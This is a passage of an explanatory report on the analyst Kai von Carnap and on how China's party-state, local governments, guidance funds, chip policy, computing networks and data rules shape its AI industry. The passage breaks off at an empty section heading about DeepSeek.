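# Kai von Carnap on China's state-driven AI innovation ecosystem

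## Von Carnap's work on Chinese technology policy

Kai von Carnap is an analyst of Chinese technology policy. He worked at the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a Berlin research institute on contemporary China, and later held an associate fellowship at the German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP), a foreign-policy think tank also in Berlin. Much of his writing concerns how China's party-state (the government and the Communist Party that runs it) sets the direction for digital technologies that private companies largely design and operate.

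Artificial intelligence (AI) is a prominent example of that arrangement. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation AI Development Plan, which aims to make the country a global AI leader by 2030. Analysts refer to the government offices, public funds, private firms, laboratories and data centres involved in this effort as an AI innovation ecosystem. Many describe it as "state-driven", though they disagree about how well the term fits.

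Von Carnap has published pieces on data, digital money, online identity and access to information, and he co-wrote one report on AI. Searches found no text under his name that covers China's AI ecosystem as a whole. MERICS has broad accounts of it, but his colleagues wrote them, so his own views have to be pieced together from his narrower work.

### From health codes to digital identities

MERICS's profile *Kai von Carnap* describes him as a "former analyst" but gives no dates. His signed work for the institute runs from 2020 to February 2024, and he had left by May of that year. According to DGAP's profile *Kai von Carnap*, he was an associate fellow in its Center for Geopolitics, Geoeconomics, and Technology from June 2024 until May 2026, and he worked on "the intersection of private actors and state-led technology development in China".

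The earliest of the publications is a 2020 report on data-driven Covid-19 management in China, which he wrote with Katja Drinhausen and Kristin Shi-Kupfer. The best-known such tool was the health code, a coloured signal on a person's phone. Green let the holder move around, while yellow or red could mean quarantine. In February 2020 the city of Hangzhou introduced a code inside Alipay, the payment app of Alibaba's affiliate Ant, and Tencent hosted similar codes inside its messaging app WeChat. The authorities had the legal power to confine people, and the companies had apps on most of the country's phones and engineers who could get a code running within days. Cities and provinces applied their own criteria, so a green code from one place was not always accepted in another, and the central government later had to press for common standards.

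It is tempting to read the health code as a small model of how China does AI. The likeness only goes so far, I think most engineers would agree

A health code is cheap software that a city can order and see working the same week, while an advanced AI system requires scarce chips, years of accumulated skill and many failed experiments.

In November 2020 von Carnap wrote a short comment on digital money for MERICS. The private payment apps Alipay and WeChat Pay already handled most mobile payments in China, and the central bank, the People's Bank of China, was testing a digital yuan alongside them. A balance in a payment app is a claim on a company, while a digital yuan is a claim on the central bank, like a banknote. In October 2020 the authorities in Shenzhen gave 50,000 residents 200 yuan each by lottery to spend in local shops. A few weeks later regulators halted the stock-market listing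 of Ant, a private company, two days before trading was due to start. The listing would have been the largest in history.

Three MERICS publications followed. A July 2022 comment dealt with data flows. *AI Entanglements* (2023), by Rebecca Arcesati, Wendy Chang, Antonia Hmaidi and Kai von Carnap, examined the ties between European and Chinese AI research. A February 2024 report, which MERICS's *Digital China* page lists under von Carnap's name, is about how hard it has become to obtain information from China.

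At DGAP he wrote a memo on his own, *The New Geopolitics of Online Identities*. A digital identity lets people prove online who they are, or prove a single fact such as their age, without sending a copy of a passport. Depending on the design, the system's operator may be able to record every time a person uses it. In China, rules for a national online identity service took effect in July 2025, and the European Union requires its member states to offer citizens a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. Von Carnap argues that Europe should be more proactive, so that approaches built on data privacy stay relevant and competitive.

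Like his China work, the memo concerns the division of labour between state and company. Chinese platforms have long had to check their users' real names, which meant collecting identity documents themselves. Under a national verification service, the state does the checking and sends the platform a confirmation. The company then holds less personal data but depends more on the state.

### How far the state drives AI

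The same question comes up in AI, where much more money is involved. In *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, Cheng and Lim (2025) report a common description of the Chinese model by others, in which the government seeks technological supremacy, uses AI for surveillance and control, and co-opts both public and private bodies, with little room for anyone else to act independently.

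In a 2026 commentary, Yang and Zhang object to the idea that state planning drives Chinese innovation entirely from the top. They point out that the leading firms in AI, electric vehicles, batteries and solar power are privately owned. This is a good objection to the crudest account of state-driven innovation, but ownership is only one means of control, and the Ant case shows how much regulators can do to a company they do not own. It is more useful to ask who chooses what to build, who pays for it and who can stop it.

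The Chinese state could block the release of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because companies needed official approval before offering them to the public. MERICS's *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble* attributes the country's late start to heavy regulatory requirements. The first eight approved models, led by Baidu's Ernie Bot, came out in August 2023, and the number approved later grew to 117. Much of the money in that market was private. Alibaba alone put billions of dollars into at least five leading start-ups while developing its own model, Qwen.

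In the July 2025 MERICS report *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, Chang, Arcesati and Hmaidi find that the government uses different strategies for different layers of the technology. It gives its heaviest support to semiconductors, which need enormous capital. It leaves the big technology companies to replace foreign software frameworks, the toolkits engineers use to build and train models. "State-driven" is therefore a fair description of chipmaking but a much looser one of the layers above it.

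Beijing has tried to pull these layers together. *China's AI Development Model in an Era of Technological Deglobalization*, a brief from April 2024, describes how it mobilises state laboratories and tasks leading firms with building their own AI ecosystems, in the hope of rallying everyone around a national mission. MERICS and the Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC) at the University of California, which published the brief jointly, expect that China may find it hard to reconcile state steering with market-led innovation. A firm may have to pass up the product its customers want to carry out a national assignment, or neglect the assignment to serve them.

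### Which claims belong to whom

None of the last three MERICS publications can be taken as von Carnap's view. The July 2025 report, by three of his co-authors on the 2023 report, appeared more than a year after he left the institute. Of the three publications, it comes closest to a full account of the ecosystem. In it, MERICS credits China with a large talent pool, ample funding, a maturing data environment and new computing infrastructure, and counts limited access to advanced chips among the weaknesses. Claims about how public money reaches AI firms, or how those firms train their models, likewise come from his colleagues or outside researchers unless they appear in a text with his name on it.

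*Große KI-Modelle für Deutschland* ("Large AI Models for Germany"), a German study from January 2023, needs the same care. It examined whether Germany should build a computing centre for training such models, and it includes a chapter comparing countries. Germany's economics ministry commissioned the study, and the German AI association led the project with several partners, including Fraunhofer IAIS, a research institute for data analysis, but not MERICS. The comparison chapter has no named author, and von Carnap is not in the lists of experts the project team interviewed.

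### Basic terms

The German study is still useful for explaining the technology. A *foundation model* is a large AI model that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. For text, training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model assigns a high probability to the actual next word or to a word the trainers have hidden. A company can train the finished model a little further on its own documents, which costs far less than starting from scratch. Large language models are the best-known kind, but the same approach works for images, sound and other data.

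According to Fraunhofer IAIS, China's first major breakthrough in this field was Wu Dao 2, a model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The academy brought together experts from several leading universities and worked closely with companies such as Xiaomi and Meituan, and the state provided a large part of the investment. Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and Huawei developed other large models in their own laboratories, so public and corporate efforts ran in parallel from early on. This was the situation at the start of 2023, before the Chinese chatbots reached the public and before DeepSeek, a private developer, became famous abroad.

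*Compute* means the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. At the end of 2022, the cloud providers compared in the German study charged between €1.94 and €3.73 an hour for one Nvidia A100, then among the strongest chips on the market. Renting a thousand of them for one 30-day training run would have cost roughly €1.4 million to €2.7 million, and leading laboratories try many designs before one works. Universities can rarely afford this. Of 125 foundation models worldwide that Fraunhofer IAIS counted from 2017 onwards, 86 per cent came from industry and 13 per cent from academic research. A government that wants advanced models therefore has to deal with companies, whatever its ideology. China faces the further difficulty that the export controls the United States introduced in October 2022 cover the A100.

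A *government guidance fund* is an investment fund that a public body sets up to draw other capital into sectors the state favours. The government puts in the first part of the money and invites banks, state-owned companies and private investors to add theirs. The fund's managers then buy stakes in companies, which, unlike grants, can make a profit but can also lose everything. According to the World Economic Forum (2026), China is putting $138 billion into a state-backed venture fund for strategic technologies. AI is only one of those technologies, and the announced size of such a fund is a poor guide to how much any AI company has received.

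The last distinction is between *central and local government*. The central authorities in Beijing write the national plans and the main regulations. Provinces and cities do most of the public spending and turn national priorities into projects such as local funds, data centres, cheap office space for start-ups and software contracts for city hospitals. They also compete with one another for promising companies. Local officials know their firms better than a ministry does, but they have reason to back whatever Beijing has just named as a priority, even if their city has no particular strength in it.

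## How plans, local governments and public money steer AI firms

Von Carnap's former colleagues at MERICS, along with several economists, lawyers and political scientists, have traced how a goal set in Beijing reaches an individual AI company. They broadly agree that the central government names AI as a priority, ministries and provinces write their own plans, cities offer subsidies and contracts, public funds buy stakes, and companies adjust their projects to qualify. They disagree about how much of this Beijing directs.

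### The 2017 plan and its local versions

The New Generation AI Development Plan aimed for a core AI industry worth more than 150 billion yuan (about $22 billion at the time) by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030, according to the political scientist Jinghan Zeng's *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2020). The plan contained much less on how to reach these targets. It set up an office in the Ministry of Science and Technology to oversee the work, but the economic planning commission, the industry ministry and the internet regulator also wanted control of AI policy.

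The central government funds some researchers directly. Luong (2024) told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that a "megaproject" has supported AI work at universities, companies and laboratories since 2018. But provinces and cities accounted for 59 per cent of public spending on science and technology in 2015–2016, up from 48 per cent in 2007–2011, according to Nesta, a British innovation foundation. Many of them also ran public venture funds before 2017. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, argues that the plan was new in directing those existing funds to AI.

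Local governments responded with ambitious targets. Zeng added up the 2020 targets of eleven provincial-level governments and got 344 billion yuan, more than twice the national goal. Shanghai alone promised 100 billion. One industry estimate put the sector's actual size in 2019 at 57 billion.

Officials have a reason to overpromise. Cheng and Lim describe a promotion system that rewards measurable growth and visible support for national priorities. Leia Wang, in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, adds that officials change posts every three to five years. They get credit for announcing a target and have often moved on before it is due.

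### What a city can offer

Shenzhen, the southern city where Huawei and Tencent have their headquarters, has one of the most generous programmes. According to Cheng and Lim, the city sets aside up to 500 million yuan a year (about $69 million) for developing and training AI models. It provides up to 100 million more to help companies pay to use such models, and another 100 million to support AI in areas such as advanced manufacturing.

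A company that trains a large model in Shenzhen can have the city pay up to half of its computing contract, or up to 60 per cent if it is a start-up. MERICS gives the limit as 10 million yuan per company per year, so a start-up with a 30 million yuan contract would receive 10 million rather than 18 million. Ten million yuan can keep a young company going for months but makes very little difference to a company as large as Alibaba. Fifty companies receiving the full amount would use up the 500 million yuan, though actual payments may be much lower.

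For a large company, permission to operate may be worth more than cash. In 2022 Wuhan let Baidu run fully driverless taxis on public roads, although China had no national law on who is liable when a driverless car causes an accident. By 2024 Baidu had more than 400 of these taxis in the city. One hit a pedestrian that year, and the city's light supervision came under scrutiny.

Public bodies also buy about $5.6 billion worth of AI a year, according to Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*. Cheng and Lim read some of the contracts and found terms that forbid companies from using state data, such as surveillance footage, to improve their commercial products, although many researchers have assumed that companies can do so. Yitu, which sold a facial recognition system to a railway police bureau, had to hand over the source code it wrote for the job,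 return all the data and delete its own copies. Huawei's contract to run cloud services for Sichuan province sets a penalty of 30 per cent of the contract's value for breaking similar rules. These contracts show only what the parties agreed, and Cheng and Lim do not rule out undisclosed sharing.

### Public money as venture capital

Wei, Ang and Jia date the first government guidance funds to 2005 in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China*. A government agency typically manages the investments and can veto any of them. The government's share of the money comes from taxes and land sales.

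Government venture money is hard to trace because most of it passes through other funds first. Beraja and colleagues combined two commercial databases of investment deals with China's company register and followed shareholdings through as many as four layers, until they reached a firm that made a product or sold a service. By their count, government funds put $184 billion into 9,623 AI firms between 2000 and 2023, or about $19 million per firm. The total depends on a broad definition of AI, because the researchers identified firms by searching their registered descriptions for keywords that included "big data" and "automation". The search found about 1.4 million companies, fewer than 1 per cent of which had received government venture money. The deal databases may also over-represent large and successful investments.

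Private venture funds cluster in the rich coastal provinces, and some poorer provinces have almost none. Government funds are spread much more evenly. Relative to the number of AI firms, they are over-represented in provinces with low incomes per head. In those provinces, funds from a firm's own area also supply a larger share of the public money. Beraja and colleagues point to China's limits on where people can settle, which stop some entrepreneurs from moving to the big technology centres. An investor in Shanghai is unlikely to hear of a promising start-up in Guizhou, in the poor south-west, but the local government may know its founders. Many public funds also have instructions to invest locally.

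Whether government investors choose good firms is harder to judge. At the time of investment, privately backed firms had produced about three times as much software as government-backed ones. By the end of 2023, the government-backed firms had increased their output by around 500 per cent. This was faster growth than the privately backed firms achieved, but large percentage increases are easier from a low base, and the government-backed firms' total output remained lower.

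When a firm received both government and private money, the government invested first in about 71 per cent of cases. Beraja and colleagues suggest that private investors treat the state's choice as a sign that a firm fits official policy. The government may also come first because public funds invest at an earlier stage. Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a summary of the research, concludes that it remains unclear whether the innovation was worth the money.

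The state's share has grown since. In *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China*, Cheng, Xu and Yang (2026) find that government venture investment has risen rapidly since 2014 and gradually came to grow faster than private investment. According to Wang, state-owned capital supplied 82 per cent of the new money that outside investors committed to Chinese venture funds in 2024. Foreign investors had largely withdrawn by then, and the crackdown on technology companies had scared off many private ones.

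Wang also reports that guidance funds had 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) in commitments by the end of 2024. This total covers every sector, includes infrastructure funds and counts promised money as well as money paid in. Nesta cites an analysis that found local authorities often pledged far more than they eventually spent under Made in China 2025, an earlier industrial programme.

The $138 billion venture fund that the World Economic Forum describes appears to be the national fund that the planning commission and the finance ministry launched in 2025. According to Wang, that fund has 100 billion yuan ($14 billion) of its own and is meant to attract a total of 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) from regional governments and private investors over its lifetime. Most of the $138 billion therefore has yet to be raised.

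### What large firms and start-ups gain and owe

The government has a more direct arrangement with the largest companies. In 2017 it named the first members of its AI "national team" and gave each a field: driverless cars for Baidu, city management for Alibaba Cloud, medical imaging for Tencent and speech for iFlytek. By 2019 the team had fifteen members. Each is supposed to build a platform that other companies in its field can use, and in return it gets official backing and a say in the rules.

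Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS reports that in July 2023 the authorities chose Baidu, Huawei, Qihoo 360, China Mobile, iFlytek and Alibaba to develop national standards for large language models, under the leadership of the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab. A standard can determine how buyers test a model for accuracy or safety. Companies that help write it can push for tests that suit their own products, and their competitors then have to adapt. China Mobile, which is state-owned, holds a stake in iFlytek and has a representative on its board.

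The state owns little of most national-team firms. In Cheng and Lim's table, its average holding across the fifteen is 6.17 per cent, and ten have no state equity. (They mention only three firms with state equity in their text, but the table shows five.) The state's 41.6 per cent stake in Hikvision, a maker of surveillance cameras, raises the average. The table covers only parent companies or main operating companies, so it can miss "golden shares" in their subsidiaries. These are stakes of around 1 per cent with special rights, such as a veto over major investments or senior appointments. A fund under the internet regulator has bought such stakes in subsidiaries of Tencent and Alibaba.

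Governments also ask large firms to help smaller ones. Beijing's city government runs a partnership plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle most intellectual tasks. Under the plan, the city opens some public datasets to developers and expects capable companies to share computing power and technology. Arcesati doubts that these companies will set competition aside to do so. Alibaba, for example, seems to have little reason to do much for a start-up that is competing for its customers.

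Start-ups get subsidies and an early investor, but the conditions can be severe. Local governments often require a company to invest part of the money in their area, whether or not that is the best place for it. More than 80 per cent of Chinese venture and private-equity deals contain a buyback clause, according to Wang. If the company misses a revenue target or the deadline for its stock-market listing, it has to buy back the investor's shares with interest. In about two-thirds of cases the founder is personally liable.

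National funds may plan for 15 to 20 years, but companies that receive the money through regional governments and private fund managers often have three to five years to show results. Founders will tend to pick projects they can finish in that time. In January 2025 the State Council told local governments not to set up funds to attract companies, and encouraged them to lower or drop their local investment requirements. In 2026, Wang still described those requirements as popular with officials.

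### Command or competition

Zeng argues that competition between provinces for talent, companies and money drove local AI schemes, and that geopolitics had little to do with it. He rejects the idea that Beijing commands China's AI development. Fourteen provinces published a total of 20 AI plans in 2015 and 2016, before the State Council issued its national plan in 2017. In his account, the national plan was a loose slogan that raised existing local schemes to national status. Some provinces later relabelled old projects as a response to it to attract central support.

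The dates only partly support Zeng. One of his examples is Guangdong's plan for "intelligent manufacturing", from February 2016. Beijing had already made smart factories a national goal in 2015 with Made in China 2025, so Guangdong may have been following a central signal. Zeng also wrote before the American export controls of 2022. In April 2025 China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for a nationwide mobilisation to make the country self-reliant in AI, which is hard to describe as a local initiative.

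The Jamestown Foundation (2025), an American research institute, sees a continuous effort by the central government that turned AGI from a distant research aim in the 2017 plan into an explicit policy goal by 2025. Yet it dates the first local AGI programmes to 2020, which is fairly close to the pattern Zeng describes.

Cheng and Lim take a middle position. They treat the state as an investor, a regulator and a buyer, and find that in each role it usually relies on incentives and negotiation. Companies also try to influence the state. In 2022 Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, used his seat on a national advisory body to propose policies that would help driverless cars reach the market. Cheng and Lim conclude that the relationship is collaborative and "not necessarily autocratic".

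That seems a little too optimistic, because a company negotiates differently with a partner it cannot refuse, as the halted Ant listing showed. The Carnegie Endowment cites reports that officials in Zhejiang province now screen investors before they can meet the leadership of DeepSeek, a private company. "State-driven" is a good description of how China sets its priorities and, increasingly, of who finances young companies, but not of how firms choose their products. Beijing can get every province to want an AI industry, but it has much less control over what the provinces build.

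### Duplicated projects and the new plans

Humanoid robots are a good example of the problem. In November 2023 the industry ministry called them a potentially disruptive technology. Provinces and cities soon had their own robot plans and funds, and within two years more than 150 manufacturers had entered the market. Wang counts 610 funding rounds, worth about 50 billion yuan, for Chinese start-ups in robotics and related fields in the first nine months of 2025. Data centres followed the same pattern, and many now run at 20 to 30 per cent of capacity.

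Some of the waste came from companies that, according to Zeng, falsely called themselves AI firms to collect subsidies. He cites a Deloitte report that put the share of fake AI companies at "90% or even 99%", though such a loose figure mainly shows how little agreement there was on what counts as AI.

Wang partly defends the waste. About 500 electric-car ventures appeared in China between 2015 and 2019, and roughly 400 later closed, but the price war left the survivors very competitive abroad. She expects AI to follow a similar course. It may, but she chose the car industry as an example after it had succeeded, and nobody knows how much of that success China could have achieved with less money.

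China's leaders are concerned about local governments duplicating one another's investments. In July 2025 Xi publicly asked whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric cars. The planning commission has told local governments to avoid such duplication and has tightened approvals for data centres.

The "AI Plus" initiative, introduced in the government's 2024 annual work report, encourages firms to put AI into factories, hospitals and schools. Before August 2025 the Carnegie Endowment considered it a rallying cry that gave ministries no specific tasks. On 26 August the State Council issued a formal policy that aims for AI devices and software agents to reach more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The policy measures success by how widely AI is used, whereas the 2017 plan measured it by the size of the AI industry. That should favour companies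 with a working product for a hospital over those with another general model. But Liaoning, a north-eastern province, still responded to AI Plus with a target based on size. It wants its own AI industry to reach 100 billion yuan by 2027, two-thirds of what the 2017 plan had wanted from the whole country by 2020.

The Communist Party's October 2025 recommendations for the 2026 to 2030 Five-Year Plan address both concerns. They call for AI Plus across the economy and for an end to ruinous price competition and local protectionism. Provincial officials are thus supposed to spread AI quickly without copying their neighbours. But it is much easier for them to get credit at their next review for a new robot factory than for leaving robotics to a neighbouring province.

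## How China builds large models: compute, data and software

Chinese provinces copied one another in building data centres, much as they did with robot factories, but data centres matter more to AI because every large model has to run in one. A model also needs data to learn from and software that lets thousands of chips work together. The state puts most of its money into chips and leaves much of the rest to companies.

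Much of the evidence on chips and software comes from von Carnap's former colleagues at MERICS. One of them, Rebecca Arcesati, wrote the 2024 brief that MERICS published with the University of California's IGCC. Von Carnap's own contribution is on data.

### Chips under export controls

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips, the software for designing them and the machines for making them. Nvidia then sold China two slower chips, the A800 and H800, until the US banned those too a year later. Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20. According to MERICS, it sold more than a million of them there in 2024, while Huawei, despite lower prices, sold only 200,000 AI chips. In April 2025 the US government began to require licences for the H20, which it would refuse by default. It reversed this policy within months, but Chinese regulators then discouraged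 companies from buying the chip. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200.

China has funded its domestic chip industry since 2014 through a national fund known as the Big Fund, whose three phases total 683 billion yuan. The fund backed Tsinghua Unigroup, which collapsed, and SMIC, which became the only Chinese manufacturer able to make 7-nanometre chips, a technology several generations behind the best. Huawei designs the leading Chinese AI chips and relies on SMIC to make them because American sanctions cut it off from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Huawei's Ascend 910B has roughly the same specifications as Nvidia's A100, and the later 910C combines two 910Bs in one package.

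The main limit is chip manufacturing. Huxiu's *全国500座智算中心* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business news site, estimates that SMIC can make about 2.6 million AI chips this year, against demand for at least 4.2 million. Alibaba and Baidu now design their own chips, and Alibaba has put more than 100,000 of them into its public cloud. But new designs don't add manufacturing capacity, and most of these companies compete for the same production lines. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes Huawei's Atlas 950 system, which joins up to 8,192 chips into one logical computer. Such systems need a lot of electricity, which China has in abundance.

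Even rich companies run short of chips. Tencent's capital spending rose by only 3 per cent in 2025, to 79.2 billion yuan, which was below its target. According to China Securities Journal (2026), Tencent's president said the company had wanted to buy chips but for a long time could not get them.

Some firms instead rent computing power abroad. The chips never enter China, but engineers in China use them over the internet. Huxiu says American rules do not forbid this. Huxiu puts investment in data centres in the Malaysian state of Johor at $49 billion, about a third of which has Chinese backing. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology policy chief, accused Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, of obtaining servers with Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips.

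### The software between chip and model

Most developers write AI programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, which has accumulated years of ready-made solutions. To move a model to a Huawei chip, they have to adapt it to Huawei's platform, CANN. In mid-2025 MERICS reported that Huawei's chips still crashed often and at random, and that a model adapted to the Ascend 910B would need significant changes to run on a later Ascend chip. Smaller companies such as Moore Threads try to make CUDA programs run on their chips unchanged. This saves developers work, but the companies have to catch up each time Nvidia updates CUDA.

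For software frameworks, one level up, Beijing relies on large companies to provide Chinese alternatives, such as Baidu's PaddlePaddle and Huawei's MindSpore. On Gitee, a Chinese code-sharing site with government backing, a search for MindSpore returned 684 results, while the American frameworks PyTorch and TensorFlow returned more than 10,000 each, even though Huawei had moved MindSpore's development there. Huawei has hedged by joining the foundation that runs PyTorch and making its chips compatible with the framework. PyTorch is free and open to everyone, so the United States would find it hard to withhold, and Chinese developers have little reason to switch.

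The problem remained after the first wave of Chinese chips. In April 2026, China Daily still blamed a shortage of advanced software platforms for high switching costs, which leave part of the country's computing capacity poorly used.

### A grid for computing power

China's planning commission launched a national computing network in 2021. It is closely tied to the "East Data, West Computing" scheme, which moves data processing to the inland provinces, where land and power are cheap. In Inner Mongolia, green electricity costs about 0.35 yuan ($0.05) per kilowatt-hour, and the air is cold enough to cool the machines for nearly ten months a year.

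Peng Cheng Lab, which the Guangdong and Shenzhen governments founded in 2018, leads one part of the network with Huawei. Its China Computing Net links AI computing centres, ordinary data centres and supercomputers that use different kinds of chips. The lab's director, Gao Wen, predicted in 2022 that computing power would become like electricity. "Where it is does not matter," he said; users would just pay and go online. Linking different chips appeals to a country short of the best ones because older American chips and new Chinese ones can serve the same customers.

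The network's software assigns each job according to its urgency, its budget and the chips it needs. Urgent jobs such as remote surgery go first, while training a large model can wait. Wang and Wu (2026), in *China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network*, quote a standards official who compares remote surgery to an ambulance in the emergency lane.

Computing power is less interchangeable than electricity, because a company whose program runs only on Nvidia chips cannot use time on Huawei's. Chips that train one model together also have to exchange results constantly, so distant centres cannot easily act as a single machine. Peng Cheng Lab and Baidu have developed a technique for training across sites with slow connections, but in practice the network is better at finding a free centre for a whole job than at merging many small centres into a large one.

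The authorities wanted the network running by 2025, but in April 2026 China Daily reported that scheduling across regions was still not fully in place. Peng Cheng Lab now hosts the national platform for monitoring and testing the network. In June the platform covered about 72 per cent of China's AI computing capacity. By the end of July it covered more capacity but only about 59 per cent of the total, based on National Data Administration figures reported in *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS* (Gao and Xiang, 2026). New centres seem to be opening faster than the platform can connect them.

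### Full data centres and empty ones

In March 2023, more than 30 Chinese cities were building or planning an AI computing centre, according to MERICS. By June 2026, over 500 were operating, and nearly 400 more were planned or under construction. Their combined capacity reached 2.45 million petaflops by the end of July, which in theory equals that of nearly eight million A100 chips. One petaflop is a million billion calculations per second. According to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026), the industry ministry wants 9.8 million petaflops by 2030.

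Sources disagree on how much of this capacity is used. Yan (2026), in *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS*, cites the industry ministry's utilisation figure of 71.4 per cent for computing facilities of all kinds. For AI computing alone, Huxiu cites a government research academy's estimate that customers used 1.4 billion of the 3.8 billion chip-hours on offer in 2025, or about 37 per cent. The server maker Inspur's research institute puts average utilisation at around 30 per cent.

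Part of the gap arises because people measure different things. Huxiu's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (2026) distinguishes five measures, including the share of racks with equipment in them, how heavily the chips are used and how much of the capacity earns money. At one centre in western China, fewer than half the racks held servers, and those servers ran at under 30 per cent of capacity, so less than 15 per cent of the planned capacity was in use. The centre cost more than 30 million yuan a year to run.

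In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) dismiss as lazy the assumption that China's data centres are empty. They mapped more than 1,000 sites with over 24 gigawatts of capacity and found that one large technology company leases about a fifth of that capacity. This can be reconciled with the low figures because the emptiest centres tend to belong to local governments, while Alibaba's chief executive says hardly a chip in its cloud is idle. City officials report to their superiors how much they invested and how many racks they installed, whereas companies look at what each answer from their models costs.

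In 2023 and 2024, many cities also planned computing centres expecting companies to train their own large models, but most companies only want to adapt or use an existing one. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) says that training a leading model takes a cluster of at least ten thousand high-end chips, while small and medium-sized centres are enough for using one. These smaller centres could still find customers, but only if they have suitable chips and software and a fast enough connection.

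### Computing vouchers

Cities try to fill the gap with vouchers that pay part of a company's computing bill. In Haizhu, a district of Guangzhou, a company with an officially registered model can recover up to half of what it spends on running or improving models, with a limit of 1.5 million yuan a year, according to Chen (2026) in *South China's Guangdong launches first 'token loan' as Chinese localities bolster support*. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, sets aside 50 million yuan a year for computing vouchers and another 20 million for "model vouchers", according to Lian (2026).

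The second kind reflects a change in what companies buy. Developers charge for the use of their models by the token, a small piece of text that is often part of a word. China's daily use rose from just over 1 trillion tokens at the start of 2025 to 140 trillion in March 2026, according to the Fujian government (2026). Many companies now need tokens from a finished model, but their city still offers them time on chips.

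Huxiu's *当算力变成消费券* (2026) describes other problems with compute vouchers. One Wuhan district requires applicants to have 5 million yuan in annual revenue or at least 20 employees, which rules out most very small start-ups. Vouchers often work only on local platforms, and the cost of moving a program there can cancel the discount. Some companies may also inflate their usage to collect more money. An innovation park in Wuhan gave one entrepreneur 200,000 free tokens with a cup of coffee, but the tokens were worth only about a dollar.

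The vouchers are small compared with what the large companies spend. Shanghai's are among the most generous, at 600 million yuan a year, but Tencent's capital investments in the first three months of 2026 were more than 50 times that. Vouchers can help a start-up through its first year, but they will not determine which companies build the leading models.

### Data that stays in China

*Beijing's watchful eye on all data flowing in and out of China*, which von Carnap published in July 2022, argued that moving data across China's border had become harder than perhaps anywhere else. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires a security review before companies export "important data", which it does not clearly define. A separate privacy law requires users' consent before companies send personal information abroad. Von Carnap attributed the difficulty partly to deliberate protection of security and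 privacy, and partly to conflicting goals and unfinished laws. Yahoo and Airbnb were among the companies that had ended operations in China.

He also described Beijing's possible remedy, the "data port", a zone with its own infrastructure, specialists and legal status, where officials can check data on its way in or out. Five were under construction in free-trade zones, and Shanghai hoped to attract 100,000 companies to its port. Von Carnap expected the ports to help Chinese firms but was unsure whether they would help foreign ones. He thought Western governments were unlikely to recognise the checks.

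In the chapter on data flows in *Fragmenting Cyberspace* (von Carnap, Hmaidi and colleagues, 2023), von Carnap and Arcesati describe China as heading "towards a state-controlled data island".

The internet regulator loosened the rules on data exports a few months later, in March 2024. A company may now assume that its data is not "important" unless an authority has told the company or announced publicly that it is. Exports of ordinary personal data on fewer than 100,000 people a year became exempt from review. Free-trade zones can also list the data that needs checking and let the rest be exported without review. These changes address much of the vagueness von Carnap complained about, though officials still decide what goes on the lists.

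China's data export rules are a minor inconvenience for a developer that trains a Chinese model in China. They matter more to one that rents chips in Malaysia, because it may have to send its training data there. The rules make it harder for Chinese companies to take their data abroad when American rules push them to train there.

Domestic data supply is a bigger worry. Plentiful images helped Chinese firms in face recognition, but MERICS finds persistent problems with the quality, and sometimes the quantity, of data for training other models. Some cities have opened public datasets to developers. The National Data Administration has a plan for high-quality, industry-specific datasets, which Yang describes in *The PRC's Token Economy Takes Shape* as an attempt to provide enough "fuel" for AI. Hospital records or factory maintenance logs could be very useful for specialised models if their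 owners agree to share them.

### From state laboratories to companies

Peng Cheng Lab supplied models as well as computing power. Huawei used the lab's machines to help train PanGu, an early Chinese language model, on Huawei chips. Officials call this the "whole-of-nation" approach, in which the state pools laboratories, companies and money to achieve a breakthrough it has prioritized.

Many companies soon began building large models. By May 2023 China had 79 foundation models. Many later ones borrowed their design from Llama, a model that the American company Meta had released for others to use. In March 2024 Zhang Yunquan, a computer scientist on a national advisory body, complained that this "battle of a hundred models" spread scarce chips too thinly. He wanted the state to form teams, as it had to develop nuclear weapons and its first satellite.

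Meanwhile, the state was deciding how tightly to control what the models produced. A draft regulation of April 2023 would have made developers responsible for the truth and accuracy of their training data, which nobody can guarantee for billions of web pages. The final version, issued that July, called for effective measures to improve the data and exempted models that a company does not offer to the public. The first eight public approvals followed in August. MERICS thinks the regulator probably wanted to help Chinese developers compete. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, see a longer cycle in which Beijing shifts the balance between control and growth according to how strong it believes China's technology and economy are. The easing of 2023, when Chinese developers were behind, fits that account.

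Competition eventually reduced the number of companies building large models, without the national team-building that Zhang had asked for. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, the start-up 01.AI said it would stop training new models and sell services based on DeepSeek's. Another start-up, Baichuan, turned to medicine. The companies still releasing major models in 2026 include Moonshot, with Kimi K3, and Zhipu, with GLM 5.3. Both models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has 345 million monthly users.

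### Two readings of DeepSeek

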